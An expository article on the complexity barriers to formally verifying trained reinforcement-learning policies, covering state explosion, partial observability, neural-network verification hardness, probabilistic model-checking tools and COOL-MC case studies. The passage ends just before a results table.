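# Complexity barriers to verifying learned agents: state explosion, partial observability and neural network hardness

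## What is being verified, and what does a hardness result say about it?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property. Engineers apply it to chips, communication protocols and control software, often by model checking, in which a program exhaustively checks a model of the system and either confirms the property or reports a violation. These methods are difficult to apply to learned agents because an agent's rule of behaviour is produced by training rather than written by hand, usually takes the form of a neural network, and operates in an environment that is partly random.

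People often cite three results from complexity theory as reasons why learned agents cannot be verified. The results concern the number of states in the environment, the agent's limited view of those states, and the neural network itself. All three are mathematically sound, but whether they apply to a particular agent depends on exactly what is being verified about it and on how much a hardness result implies about individual cases.

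### Chains, decisions and observations

A Markov chain is a system that moves from state to state at random, without anyone choosing the moves. The probability of each move depends only on the present state. Formally, a Markov chain consists of a finite set S of states, an initial state, and a probability P(s, s′) of moving from s to s′ for every pair of states, where the probabilities out of each state sum to 1.

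In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent also chooses an action a from a finite set A in each state. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ depends on both s and a, and is written P(s, a, s′). *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) gives the example of a robot on a grid of six cells. If the robot chooses "east" in a certain cell, it moves east with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4.

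A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP with an additional set O of observations and a function obs from S to O. In state s, the agent receives only obs(s), not s itself. Two states with the same observation must have the same available actions, since otherwise the agent could use the available actions to tell them apart.

A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. In general, it is a function from histories (everything that has happened so far) to probability distributions over actions. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, or in a POMDP the current observation. A policy for a POMDP must assign the same distribution to any two histories that contain the same observations and actions. Memory can matter a great deal in a POMDP. In a second version of the robot example, two cells look the same to the robot, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that a policy with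 one fixed move for both cells has no chance of reaching the goal while avoiding a hazard. A policy that counts its moves, going east twice and then south, can succeed.

Once somebody fixes the policy, no choices remain, and what is left is the induced Markov chain. For an MDP and a memoryless policy σ that picks action a in state s with probability σ(s, a), its transition probabilities are

P_σ(s, s′) = Σ_a σ(s, a) · P(s, a, s′).

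For a policy with finitely many memory values, the same construction works on pairs of an environment state and a memory value. A policy with unlimited memory also induces a chain, but the chain's states are whole histories, and there are infinitely many of them.

Most of the properties in question concern either reachability, the probability of ever entering a set of target states, or safety, the probability of never entering a set of bad states. The safety probability is 1 minus the probability of reaching the bad states, so any method for reachability also handles safety. Both types have versions with a limit on the number of steps. Richer properties exist, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", but all the difficulties with environments described below already arise for reachability.

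### A sand castle in four states

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, illustrate their definitions with somebody building a sand castle at the beach. Two yes/no variables, whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle, give four states. The builder has two actions. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. Building produces a castle with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one, because the waves interfere. A failed attempt behind a moat destroys the moat half of the time, and further building on a finished castle costs the moat with probability 1/4. This is the whole MDP:

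| State | If the builder digs | If the builder builds |
|---|---|---|
| bare sand | moat 1/2, bare 1/2 | castle 1/4, bare 3/4 |
| moat only | moat 1 | both 1/2, moat 1/4, bare 1/4 |
| castle only | both 1/2, castle 1/2 | castle 1 |
| both | both 1 | both 3/4, castle 1/4 |

Take the policy that digs if there is no moat and otherwise builds. It selects one entry from each row, and the selected entries form the induced Markov chain:

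| From / to | bare | moat | castle | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bare sand | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| moat only | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| castle only | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

How likely is a castle within three steps, starting from bare sand? Write f_k(s) for the probability of having a castle within k steps from state s. With no steps left, f_0 is 0 for bare sand and for the moat. For the two states with a castle it is always 1. Each further step averages over the chain's next states:

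- f_1(bare) = 0 and f_1(moat) = 1/2
- f_2(bare) = 1/2 · 0 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4
- f_2(moat) = 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 0 = 5/8
- f_3(bare) = 1/2 · 1/4 + 1/2 · 5/8 = 7/16

One can check the answer by listing the ways the plan can succeed. Digging and building can both work the first time (1/4), both can work after one failed dig (1/8), or building can work on the second attempt if the moat survives the first (1/16). The sum is again 7/16, or 0.4375. By coincidence, Littman and colleagues report the same figure for a different plan, which digs twice and then builds whatever the sand looks like.

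### One policy or every policy

Suppose the requirement is to build a castle within three steps with probability at least 0.4. The builder above meets it, which answers the fixed-policy question of whether this policy satisfies the property.

The all-policies question is whether every policy does. Here the answer is no, because a builder who only digs has probability 0. The best achievable probability is 37/64, about 0.58. A builder reaches it by never digging and trying three times, which gives probability 1 − (3/4)³ of succeeding at least once. Digging first and then playing optimally gives slightly less, 36/64. The sensible-looking policy has probability 7/16, noticeably below the best, and an analysis of only the best and worst cases would not have produced that figure.

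Verifying a single policy is easily confused with verifying an MDP, which in the textbook sense means checking every policy. Kwiatkowska and colleagues, for example, define the verification problem with a quantifier over all strategies. There are good reasons for this definition. Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe (2026), in *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, note that the choices may belong to a component whose behaviour is unknown or adversarial, in which case the guarantee has to cover all of them. A trained agent, however, has one policy. A bound that holds for every policy covers that agent too, but if the bound fails, we learn only that some policy breaks it, perhaps one that no training run would ever produce.

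Both questions are tractable when the input lists the states one by one. For a fixed policy and no limit on steps, the reachability probabilities x(s) solve a system of linear equations, with one unknown per state. In the example x is 1 for the two castle states, and the others satisfy

x(bare) = 1/2 · x(bare) + 1/2 · x(moat)
x(moat) = 1/2 + 1/4 · x(moat) + 1/4 · x(bare).

The first equation makes the two unknowns equal, and the second then makes them 1, so this builder is certain to get a castle eventually. In general, one first uses a simple graph search to find every state that cannot reach the target, and sets x to 0 for those states. One then solves for the rest by elimination, which takes a number of arithmetic operations that grows roughly with the cube of the number of states. If the policy is a neural network, building the chain requires only the network's output in each state. *Probabilistic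 Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) describes a method for trained policies that works for a network of any size, provided that the policy is memoryless and that states and actions are discrete.

The all-policies question looks much worse. With N states and two actions in each, there are 2^N deterministic memoryless policies: 16 for the sand castle, and more than anyone could enumerate for N in the hundreds. Linear programming, the minimisation or maximisation of a linear quantity under linear inequalities, avoids the enumeration. To find the highest reachability probability, minimise the sum of all x(s) subject to x = 1 on target states, x ≥ 0 everywhere, and for every other state s and every action a

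x(s) ≥ Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′).

Any numbers that satisfy these inequalities are upper bounds on what any policy can achieve, and the smallest such numbers are what the best policy achieves. The linear program has one inequality per state and action, so it is about as large as the MDP, and algorithms for linear programming run in polynomial time. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) explains that the numbers also serve as a certificate, which a third party can check without trusting the software that found it.

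To find the lowest probability, one reverses the inequalities and maximises, but this can give the wrong answer when actions can loop forever, as in the sand castle example. Digging when there is already a moat changes nothing, so its constraint is x(moat) ≤ x(moat), which excludes nothing. The program then returns 1, although the probability is 0 for a builder who digs forever. Funke and colleagues assume there are no such loops and refer to a standard preprocessing step that removes them. Practical tools mostly use value iteration instead of either form of the program. It repeats the step-by-step averaging of the previous calculation, choosing the best action at each step. Bao and colleagues note that it can need exponentially many rounds in the worst case but often beats general linear-programming software on the usual benchmarks.

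### What a completeness theorem means

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources that the best algorithm needs. A problem here is an infinite collection of yes/no questions of the same form, and each question is an instance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the standard measure of an algorithm's running time at size n, which is the maximum over all inputs of size n, so one slow input out of billions is enough to determine it.

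These are the classes that matter for verification.

| Class | Which problems it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in time polynomial in the input size | Do two whole numbers have a common divisor above 1? |
| NP | A "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time | Does some assignment of true and false satisfy a Boolean formula? (SAT) |
| coNP | A "no" has such a proof | Is a formula true under every assignment? |
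| PP | A randomised polynomial-time procedure is right more often than not, possibly by a hair | Do more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula? |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory, however long it takes | Is a formula true whose variables carry "for all" and "there exists" in turn? |
| EXPTIME | Solvable in exponential time | Does White have a winning strategy from a given position on an n × n chessboard? |
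| NEXPTIME | A "yes" has a proof of exponential length, checkable in exponential time | Can three colours suffice for a network of 2^n nodes whose links a small circuit computes? |
| Undecidable (outside all of these) | No algorithm answers every instance correctly | Does a given program ever halt? |

From P to NEXPTIME, each class contains the ones above it, except that neither NP nor coNP is known to contain the other. P is provably smaller than EXPTIME. Nearly everyone in the field believes that P is also smaller than NP, PP and PSPACE, but this has not been proved.

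A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. If a verification problem is NP-complete, then any Boolean formula can be translated in polynomial time into a verification instance with the same answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for all verification instances would therefore give one for every problem in NP. If P and NP differ, every algorithm for the verification problem exceeds any given polynomial bound on some instances. Those instances may resemble the translated formulas in the proof rather than any system an engineer has built.

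"Size" here means the length of the written input. The encyclopedia illustrates this with factoring. Trying every possible divisor of x takes about x steps, but x takes only about log x digits to write down, so the number of steps grows exponentially with the length of the input. Sixty binary digits are enough to write a number greater than the age of the universe in seconds. The same thing happens with environments. The linear program above is polynomial in the number of states, but a description using thirty yes/no variables fits on a page and covers about a billion states. The same algorithm can therefore be polynomial in the number of states and exponential in the length of the description.

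### Easy instances of a hard problem

SAT is the standard NP-complete problem, yet industry solves instances of it every day. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) notes that solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables from hardware verification, software analysis and planning. These solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). They guess values for variables, and when the guesses lead to a contradiction, they derive a new constraint that rules out the same mistake.

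Some formulas are still hard for solvers. One classic family encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no sharing. The claim is obviously false, but CDCL solvers produce proofs in a restricted logical system where every refutation of it is exponentially long, whether or not P equals NP. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) reports that solvers also need exponential time on random formulas with a fixed ratio of constraints to variables, yet handle industrial formulas well enough to have helped validate parts of the Intel Core i7 processor.

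Practical instances can also be hard. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how solving time grows on 766 families of formulas from a hardware model-checking benchmark. Each family asks whether a circuit can go wrong within K steps, for K from 1 to 100. Solving time grew linearly in 333 families, polynomially in 268 and exponentially in 148, with 17 unclassified. About a fifth of these industrial families therefore showed the exponential growth feared from worst-case theory, and no obvious feature of the formulas distinguished them from the rest. These labels come from fitting curves over a hundred depths, and the solver had several standard optimisations switched off, so a full-strength solver might well give a different split.

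There is also no settled theory of which instances are easy. Zhang and colleagues found that three older candidates, including the ratio of constraints to variables, fail to separate the linear families from the exponential ones. Their own candidate, the proofdoor, does better. A proofdoor divides a formula into consecutive chunks so that a short summary carries everything needed from one chunk to the next. Singh and colleagues prove that formulas with sufficiently small proofdoors have short refutations, which an idealised solver can find. They also prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a family of formulas has short proofs. For now, the way to find out whether a class of practical instances is tractable is to run the solver on it.

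### The three barriers

With these definitions the three results are short to state.

The first barrier is state explosion. A factored description gives only the variables and the rules for how they change, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Methods that run in polynomial time when the states are listed can therefore take exponential time in the length of a factored description. This affects both the fixed-policy question and the all-policies question.

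The second concerns partial observability. No algorithm can decide, for every POMDP and every threshold, whether there is a policy that reaches a target with probability above the threshold in an unlimited number of steps. This question is about all possible policies.

The third concerns the network. For a ReLU network, whose units output the larger of zero and their input, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given region leads to an output in a forbidden region. This problem involves only a single pass through the network, with no environment or sequence of steps.

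## Why does the state space explode, and what does a compact description buy?

Twenty yes/no variables have 2^20 combinations of values, about a million. A hundred variables have 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30. The number of states grows the same way in environments with several moving parts. Ten robots that can each stand in 50 places have 50^10, or roughly 10^17, joint positions.

The methods described so far use a table of transition probabilities. Liberatore (2011), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, calculates the size of this table for an agent that can toss any one of ten coins. There are 2^10 states and ten actions. A full table has a probability for every action and every pair of states, so it contains 10 · 2^20 numbers, even though one sentence can describe the situation. Most of these ten million numbers are zero because a toss can lead to only two states, so a sensible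 program would store only the 20,480 nonzero ones.

Such a sparse table saves a great deal of memory, but it too soon becomes too large as the number of states grows. The estimates below assume eight bytes per number in the full table, and ten possible next states per state, at sixteen bytes each, in the sparse table.

| Variables | States | Full table, one action | Sparse table, one action |
|---|---|---|---|
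| 10 | 1,024 | 8 MB | 0.2 MB |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 9 TB | 168 MB |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 9 million TB | 172 GB |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 10^13 TB | 176 TB |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 10^49 TB | 2 × 10^20 TB |

A computer with 128 GB of memory can hold the full table for up to 16 variables and the sparse one for up to 29. These figures count every combination of values. A program that starts from the initial state and follows the transitions stores only the combinations the system can reach, which can be far fewer.

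### One decision tree per variable

A factored description avoids the table. In Littman and colleagues' version, each action has one small decision tree for each variable. The tree tests the values of some other variables and ends in the probability that its own variable is true after the action. The trees have a fixed order, and a later tree may also test the new values of earlier trees' variables.

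In the sand castle example, the action of building has a castle tree followed by a moat tree. The castle tree gives the number 1 if there is already a castle. Otherwise it gives 1/2 with a moat and 1/4 without one. The moat tree gives 0 if there was no moat and 3/4 if there was both a moat and a castle. If there was a moat but no castle, it gives 1 if the attempt to build has just succeeded and 1/2 if it has not.

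To get the probability of moving from s to s′, one looks up the number ρ_i for each variable i and multiplies:

P(s, a, s′) = Π_i q_i, where q_i = ρ_i if variable i is true in s′, and q_i = 1 − ρ_i if it is false.

Starting with only a moat, the probability of ending with both a castle and a moat is 1/2 · 1 = 1/2, and the probability of ending with only the moat is 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. The probability of ending with a castle but no moat is 1/2 · (1 − 1) = 0. The order matters because multiplying the separate probabilities that the castle appears (1/2) and that the moat disappears (1/4) would give 1/8 for this last outcome, which never happens.

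A compact description can be far smaller than an explicit one. With 100 variables and trees that each test at most five values, an action needs at most 100 · 2^5 = 3,200 numbers. Computing the probability of any single transition and drawing a random next state also remain fast, but anything that requires a sum over all states is still slow. Other factored formats include Bayesian networks and the modelling languages of verification tools. Littman and colleagues point out that one can translate the common planning formats into one another in polynomial time, so their results do not depend on the choice of trees.

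### How much harder the questions become

Littman and colleagues compare the difficulty of questions about listed and factored environments. The plans they consider are controllers no larger than the description of the environment. An acyclic plan never returns to an earlier step, so it stops after a limited number of actions, while a looping plan can run forever.

Two more complexity classes are needed here. PL is the version of PP limited to memory logarithmic in the input size, and it lies inside P. NP^PP contains the problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with a PP computation, and it lies between PP and PSPACE.

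| Question | States listed | Factored description |
|---|---|---|
| Does a given acyclic plan reach the goal with probability above a threshold? | PL-complete | PP-complete |
| Does a given looping plan? | PL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Does some small acyclic plan? | NP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Does some small looping plan? | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Does any plan at all, within a polynomial number of steps? | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
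| Does any plan at all, without a limit on steps? | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

The first two rows are questions about a fixed policy, and the last two are about all policies. Among the factored entries, only the last has been proven to require more than polynomial time.

As Liberatore notes, the problems look easier in the left-hand column only because the list of states is exponentially long, so the column gives no reason to write out the states first.

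The table also shows that the problem is harder for arbitrary policies than for small ones. Littman and colleagues observe that the last row is harder than the fourth only because some environments require plans too large to write down compactly. Liberatore proves that, over a limited number of steps, some factored MDPs have no optimal policy that a polynomial-size circuit can compute, unless several complexity classes that almost everyone believes to be different are equal. A bound that covers all policies can therefore depend on policies that no network of practical size could implement.

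### A computer inside the environment

The PSPACE result has a short proof, which encodes any computation with limited memory as an environment. At each step, a string of bits fully describes the machine: its memory contents, read position and internal state. Each bit becomes a variable of the environment. A small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates computes the next string from the current one, and each gate becomes another variable with a very small decision tree. The trees follow the order of the gates, so a single action carries out one step of the computation.

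The environment has only this one action, and the policy repeats it forever. The goal is the variable that records whether the computation has accepted its input. The policy reaches the goal with probability 1 if the computation accepts and 0 otherwise. Verifying this policy is therefore as hard as predicting the outcome of any computation that uses polynomial memory. The environment involves no randomness or choice, so neither can be the source of the difficulty.

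The difficulty comes from the length of the run. Suppose that 100 variables are the digits of a binary number and that the only action adds 1. Each digit changes exactly when the digit below it has just gone from true to false, so its tree needs to test only three values. Starting from zero, the variables are all true for the first time after 2^100 − 1 steps. We can work this out for a counter without running it, but no such shortcut is known for computations in general.

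The same question is no harder than PSPACE because a verifier can compute each table entry from the trees when it needs it, without storing the whole table. With listed states, PL-completeness means that memory logarithmic in the number of states is enough, so 2^n states need only memory proportional to n. The memory estimates above therefore apply to particular algorithms, not to the problem itself. But a program that saves memory this way has to recompute the same entries repeatedly, and nobody knows how to keep its running time below exponential.

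Short runs are hard for a different reason. Littman and colleagues construct an action that gives random values to n variables and reaches the goal if those values satisfy a Boolean formula. The probability of reaching the goal is above 1/2 exactly when more than half of all assignments satisfy the formula. A single assignment can determine whether this holds, so the probability may differ from 1/2 by as little as 2^−n. A few thousand simulated runs would estimate the probability well, but with a gap this small they would not show whether it is above 1/2.

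### What changes when the policy is a neural network

None of the theorems so far is about neural networks, although Liberatore's comes close. He represents the policy as a circuit that takes the state as input and outputs the action. Each state has a number attached to it, called a reward, which the agent collects on reaching that state. Liberatore proves that deciding whether the policy's expected reward exceeds a given number is PP-complete when the number of steps is polynomial. A network with fixed-precision weights is easy to convert into such a circuit, so his upper bound applies to it.

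For an unlimited number of steps, the corresponding claim is an inference from the proof by Littman and colleagues. Their upper bound requires only that a machine can compute any entry of the induced Markov chain in polynomial memory. For a neural policy σ, this entry is Σ_a σ(s, a) · P(s, a, s′). The network gives the first factor in polynomial time and the decision trees give the second, so the fixed-policy question stays in PSPACE. If the network has polynomially many bits of internal memory, one can treat them as additional variables. The lower bound also carries over, because the hard environments have only one action, which every policy must take.

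Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (2013) write in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* that one can apply their results to policies in general, and that for finite-state plans it matters very little whether the true state is observable.

A larger network therefore multiplies the worst-case running time by a polynomial factor, while the exponential factor comes from the environment. Fixing the policy also lowers the complexity from EXPTIME to PSPACE, but this helps little in practice because the known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case either way.

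### Approximate answers

Engineers rarely need an exact probability, but for factored MDPs approximation is also hard in the worst case. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) prove in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that it is EXPTIME-hard to approximate the best achievable reward to within any fixed amount k, even though the agent sees the full state.

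Their proof turns a Boolean circuit into a walk in which an agent starts at the output gate and moves backwards towards the inputs. At an OR gate the agent chooses which incoming wire to follow, and at an AND gate the wire is random. (NOT gates need one extra bit.) The agent collects a reward if it arrives at an input with value 1. Some policy collects the reward every time if and only if the circuit's output is 1. A small circuit can describe an exponentially large one, and the walk through the large circuit then has a factored description about the size of the small circuit. Computing the output of a circuit described in this way is EXPTIME-complete.

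The failures may be extremely rare, so Lusena and colleagues need an enormous reward for them to noticeably change the average. For a description of size m, the reward is 2 to the power 2^(m+k+1), a number with exponentially many digits. No realistic task has rewards this large, and a reachability probability can never exceed 1, so the theorem does not directly cover the questions in this section.

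Even approximating the probability of reaching a goal over an unlimited number of steps is PSPACE-hard, for a fixed policy as well as for all policies. In the construction that places a computer inside the environment, this probability is exactly 0 or 1, so any estimate with an error below 1/2 reveals which it is. Over a short run, simulation gives a good estimate for a fixed policy, so the difficulty depends on how long the environment can run before something relevant happens.

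Simulating one policy does not find the best one, however, and the best achievable probability is hard to approximate even over short runs. Lusena and colleagues describe a game in which a player's choices and coin flips alternately set the variables of a Boolean formula, and the player wins if the formula comes out true. It is PSPACE-hard to distinguish formulas on which the player can win almost every time from those on which every strategy almost always loses. The game is easy to write as a factored MDP that ends after one step per variable.

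Lusena and colleagues stress that fast algorithms may well give nearly optimal answers on many instances, but without a guarantee for every instance. They describe the existing methods for factored MDPs as often highly effective, though all of them either take exponential time in the worst case or come with weak guarantees.

### Regularities that make large models manageable

Practical tools rely on the environment having more structure than an arbitrary computation, such as repetition in the transition table. A binary decision diagram represents a set of states as a decision tree that tests the variables in a fixed order and stores identical subtrees only once. For example, the set of all states of 100 true-or-false variables in which an even number are true has 2^99 members, but its diagram needs at most two nodes per variable because it only has to track whether the count so far is even.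 If the leaves hold numbers instead of yes or no, the same data structure can store transition probabilities. *Bayesian Inference by Symbolic Model Checking* (2020) notes that a program can also solve the linear equations for reachability in this form.

Diagrams work less well for the solution than for the model. If every state has a different probability of reaching the target, the diagram needs a separate endpoint for each state and is no longer compact. This may partly explain the scalability gap between probabilistic and non-probabilistic verification that Polgreen, Brain and colleagues describe in *Verifying Reachability Properties in Markov Chains via Incremental Induction* (2019). Probabilistic tools depend on explicit tables or decision diagrams, whereas other verifiers also have techniques such as IC3, which builds a proof from many small constraints on the variables. Polgreen and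 colleagues adapted IC3 to Markov chains and consider the result a step towards more scalable checking of rare events.

Symmetry is another kind of structure. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same relevant properties and the same total probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. A tool can merge bisimilar states without changing any reachability probability. Suppose a policy for Liberatore's ten coins always tosses a randomly chosen coin, and the target is ten heads. Then only the number of heads, k, matters. It falls by 1 with probability k/20, rises by 1 with probability (10 − k)/20, and otherwise stays the same. Merging reduces the 1,024 states to 11. For 20 identical machines with four conditions each, counting how many machines are in each condition reduces about 10^12 states to 1,771.

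A trained policy can destroy this advantage. If the network treats the third coin slightly differently from the seventh, the induced Markov chain is no longer symmetric, even though the environment is. Networks are seldom exactly symmetric unless they are designed to be. Decision diagrams have a similar problem, since there is no reason to expect a network's choices to have a small diagram.

Abstraction merges similar states and gives an interval instead of an exact answer. For the builder who digs if there is no moat and otherwise builds, we can merge the two states without a castle. From the merged state, the chance of producing a castle in the next step is either 0 (if there is really no moat) or 1/2 (if there is one). Treating this uncertainty as a choice turns the chain into a small MDP. In this MDP, the lowest probability of a castle within three steps is 0 and the highest is 1 − (1/2)³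 = 7/8, while the true value is 7/16. This interval proves that the probability is below 0.9, but not that it is at least 0.4. To prove the second claim, the tool has to refine the abstraction by splitting the merged state again. The method saves work if a coarse division already separates the states that matter. With a neural policy, the tool must also determine what the network does on every state in a merged group, which is itself a verification problem.

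Partial exploration, which builds only the part of the model that the system is likely to visit, suits a fixed policy better. The tool computes a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target by assuming that every unexplored state fails to reach it, and an upper bound by assuming that every one succeeds. If the system leaves the explored part with probability at most 0.001, the bounds differ by at most 0.001, however many states lie outside. A policy that stays in a small region of a vast environment is therefore much easier to check than the whole environment. The method helps little if the policy visits states evenly across the environment.

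### What the tools manage in comparisons

Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) concede in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* that no single method works best for all models. Storm includes explicit tables, decision diagrams, bisimulation and abstraction, and leaves the choice to the user.

Developers of such tools compare them in a friendly competition called QComp. The 2019 edition had nine tools and 100 basic problems, and the 2020 edition used the same problems to examine how reliable the answers are. Reliability is a concern because standard value iteration stops when its numbers hardly change any more, and they can still be far from correct at that point. For example, suppose a chain reaches its target with probability 10^−7 in each step and otherwise stays where it is. A program that stops when the change falls below 10^−6 will return a probability near 0, although the correct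 answer is 1. Hensel and colleagues therefore call the standard method strictly speaking unsound, and Storm offers alternatives with guarantees, including exact arithmetic.

The 2023 edition measured how well several engines build the complete list of states. In *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024) report starting with 229 benchmarks and excluding 25 that no tool could handle within 30 minutes or at all. The results below are for the other 204, run on a 16-core machine with 128 GB of memory.

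| Engine | Completed | Language feature unsupported | Out of time | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, explicit | 202 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Storm, through decision diagrams | 195 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Modest Toolset | 194 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Momba | 159 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Momba, parallel version | 154 | 45 | 5 | 0 |

Most failures are due to features of the modelling language, not size. This is encouraging, but it probably makes the tools look better than they are, because a model is more likely to enter a benchmark collection if some tool can already analyse it. The test also covers only building the states, not the calculation that follows. The explicit engines needed memory in proportion to the number of states, as expected. Decision diagrams helped only on larger models, and even there they were rarely faster than the Modest Toolset's explicit engine.

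More informative about size is another part of the competition, on stochastic games, which are MDPs with a second player. Andriushchenko and colleagues give times for building and solving each game, in seconds:

| Game | States | Decision diagrams (PRISM-games) | Explicit (PRISM-games) | Explicit (Tempest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMec | 50,003 | 46 | 290 | 13 |
| avoid | 1,436,404 | 241 | out of time | 13 |
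| hallway_human | 2,025,000 | 4 | 50 | 101 |
| safe_nav, smaller | 2,592,845 | 16 | 544 | 519 |
| investors | 14,569,251 | 63 | out of memory | 171 |
| safe_nav, larger | 17,052,941 | 111 | out of time | out of time |

Only the decision diagrams could handle the largest game. But they took more than twice as long on "avoid", which has fewer than a tenth as many states, and Tempest solved that game almost twenty times faster than they did. Another algorithm in the comparison, a variant of value iteration that computes upper and lower bounds, ran out of time on a version of BigMec with only 20,003 states. Memory limits how many states an explicit table can hold, but below that limit the number of states is a poor guide to whether a tool will finish.

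## How large a problem can a trained policy be model-checked on?

The benchmarks in that competition contain no neural network. Adding one may make checking harder, but a fixed policy also saves work, because a tool never has to build the parts of the environment that the policy cannot reach. In *COOL-MC*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) present a program of the same name that saves work in this way. It connects the model checker Storm to policies from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The user supplies the trained network, a property, and a description of the environment in PRISM, a modelling language for probabilistic systems.

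### Building the chain state by state

The program constructs the induced Markov chain as follows.

1. Start a list that contains only the initial state.
2. Take a state from the list, feed its variables to the network and read off the action.
3. Look up which states can follow this action, and with what probabilities. Record them as transitions of the chain, and ignore all other actions.
4. Add every successor that has not come up before to the list.
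5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list is empty. Then pass the chain to Storm, which solves the equations for the property.

Suppose the builder from the earlier example, who digs if there is no moat and otherwise builds, is checked for the probability of ever having a castle. On bare sand the policy digs, which leads to bare sand or a moat. With a moat it builds, which leads to bare sand, a moat alone, or a moat with a castle. The property holds in this last state, so the program does not continue from there, and its list of states to explore is empty. The chain has three states and took two queries to the policy. The fourth state, a castle without a moat, is never reached. For a builder who never digs, the chain has only two states.

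The network's size matters little in this procedure. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of maintenance policies for three bridges, uses a network with four hidden layers of 512 units. It has about 800,000 weights, so one query takes about 800,000 multiplications. Querying the network once for each state in a chain of 27,856 states therefore takes about 23 billion multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds.

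The NP-completeness of network verification does not matter here either, because the program only runs the network on single states and never has to analyze a whole region of inputs. For the same reason, the network can have any architecture. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) even replace the network with a language model. They describe each state of a small task in words and read the action from the reply, with fixed random seeds so that the same prompt always produces the same reply.

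Verification still takes longer when the policy is slow to run. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) compared simulated quantum circuits with ordinary neural networks as policies. In a game where a chicken crosses a road, both produced chains with 496 states and 2,080 transitions, but verification took 84 seconds for the quantum policy and 4 seconds for the ordinary one. On an icy grid with 17 states, the times were 6 and 0.2 seconds.

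### Three practical problems

Recent studies apply COOL-MC to blood supplies, bridges and intensive care. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) examines a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank, where they expire within about five days. A state consists of the weekday, the stock at each of five ages, the pending order and a marker for the phase of the day. These eight variables have 12.4 billion combinations. Most cannot occur, partly because the total stock cannot exceed 30 units, and the full MDP has about 1.7 million states. The trained policy reaches only about 5,200 of them within the 200 steps (100 days) that Gross considers.

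In the bridge study, the policy chooses one of four maintenance options for each bridge every year, within a budget. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a model of sepsis treatment based on about 17,000 patient records.

| Problem and property | Full MDP: states | Full MDP: transitions | Chain: states | Chain: transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
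| Platelets: stock runs out | 1,684,220 | 20,369,593 | 5,209 | 41,987 |
| Platelets: stock is full | 1,684,220 | 20,369,593 | 5,115 | 40,770 |
| Bridges: one fails | 156,579 | 50,915,203 | 27,856 | 227,468 |
| Bridges: one is in poor condition | 156,579 | 50,915,203 | 5,174 | 31,494 |
| Sepsis: patient survives | 717 | 112,821 | 717 | 35,045 |

For the bridges, the number of states falls by a factor of less than 6, but the number of transitions falls by a factor of more than 200, because the full MDP has up to 63 affordable combinations of repairs in each state and the chain keeps only one. The size of the chain also depends on the property being checked. A bridge reaches poor condition long before it fails, so the program can stop there when checking for poor condition. That check took 6.5 seconds on a machine with 16 GB of memory, and checking for failure took 51 seconds.

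Run times can be much longer for reasons unrelated to size. *COOL-MC* also tests how the bridge policy behaves if its input always shows the same year of the four-year budget cycle. One of the resulting chains has only 18,218 states but took 1,788 seconds, and the slowest took 2,540 seconds. The software that alters the network's input presumably adds the extra time.

Storm could solve the full MDP in all three studies, so they are weak evidence that the shortcut extends the range of problems one can verify. The full solutions also show that two of the trained policies are suboptimal. The platelet policy runs out of stock with probability 2.9%, compared with about 3 × 10^−10 for an optimal policy. The bridge policy fails with probability 3.55%, compared with zero for an optimal policy. The sepsis policy is optimal, with a survival probability of 87.5%, but its training used the solution of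 the full MDP. The network first learned to copy an optimal policy, and during further training a filter replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one.

On problems of this size, an engineer can therefore compute a better policy directly. Verifying the trained policy is still useful if someone intends to deploy it, or if a network can generalise to patients outside the model, as Gross hopes in the sepsis study.

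### Where the full model no longer fits

The original experiments from 2022 include a case that goes beyond the full MDP. Gross, Jansen and colleagues used a laptop with 8 GB of memory and several small games and control tasks. These are the results for most of them, with times in seconds:

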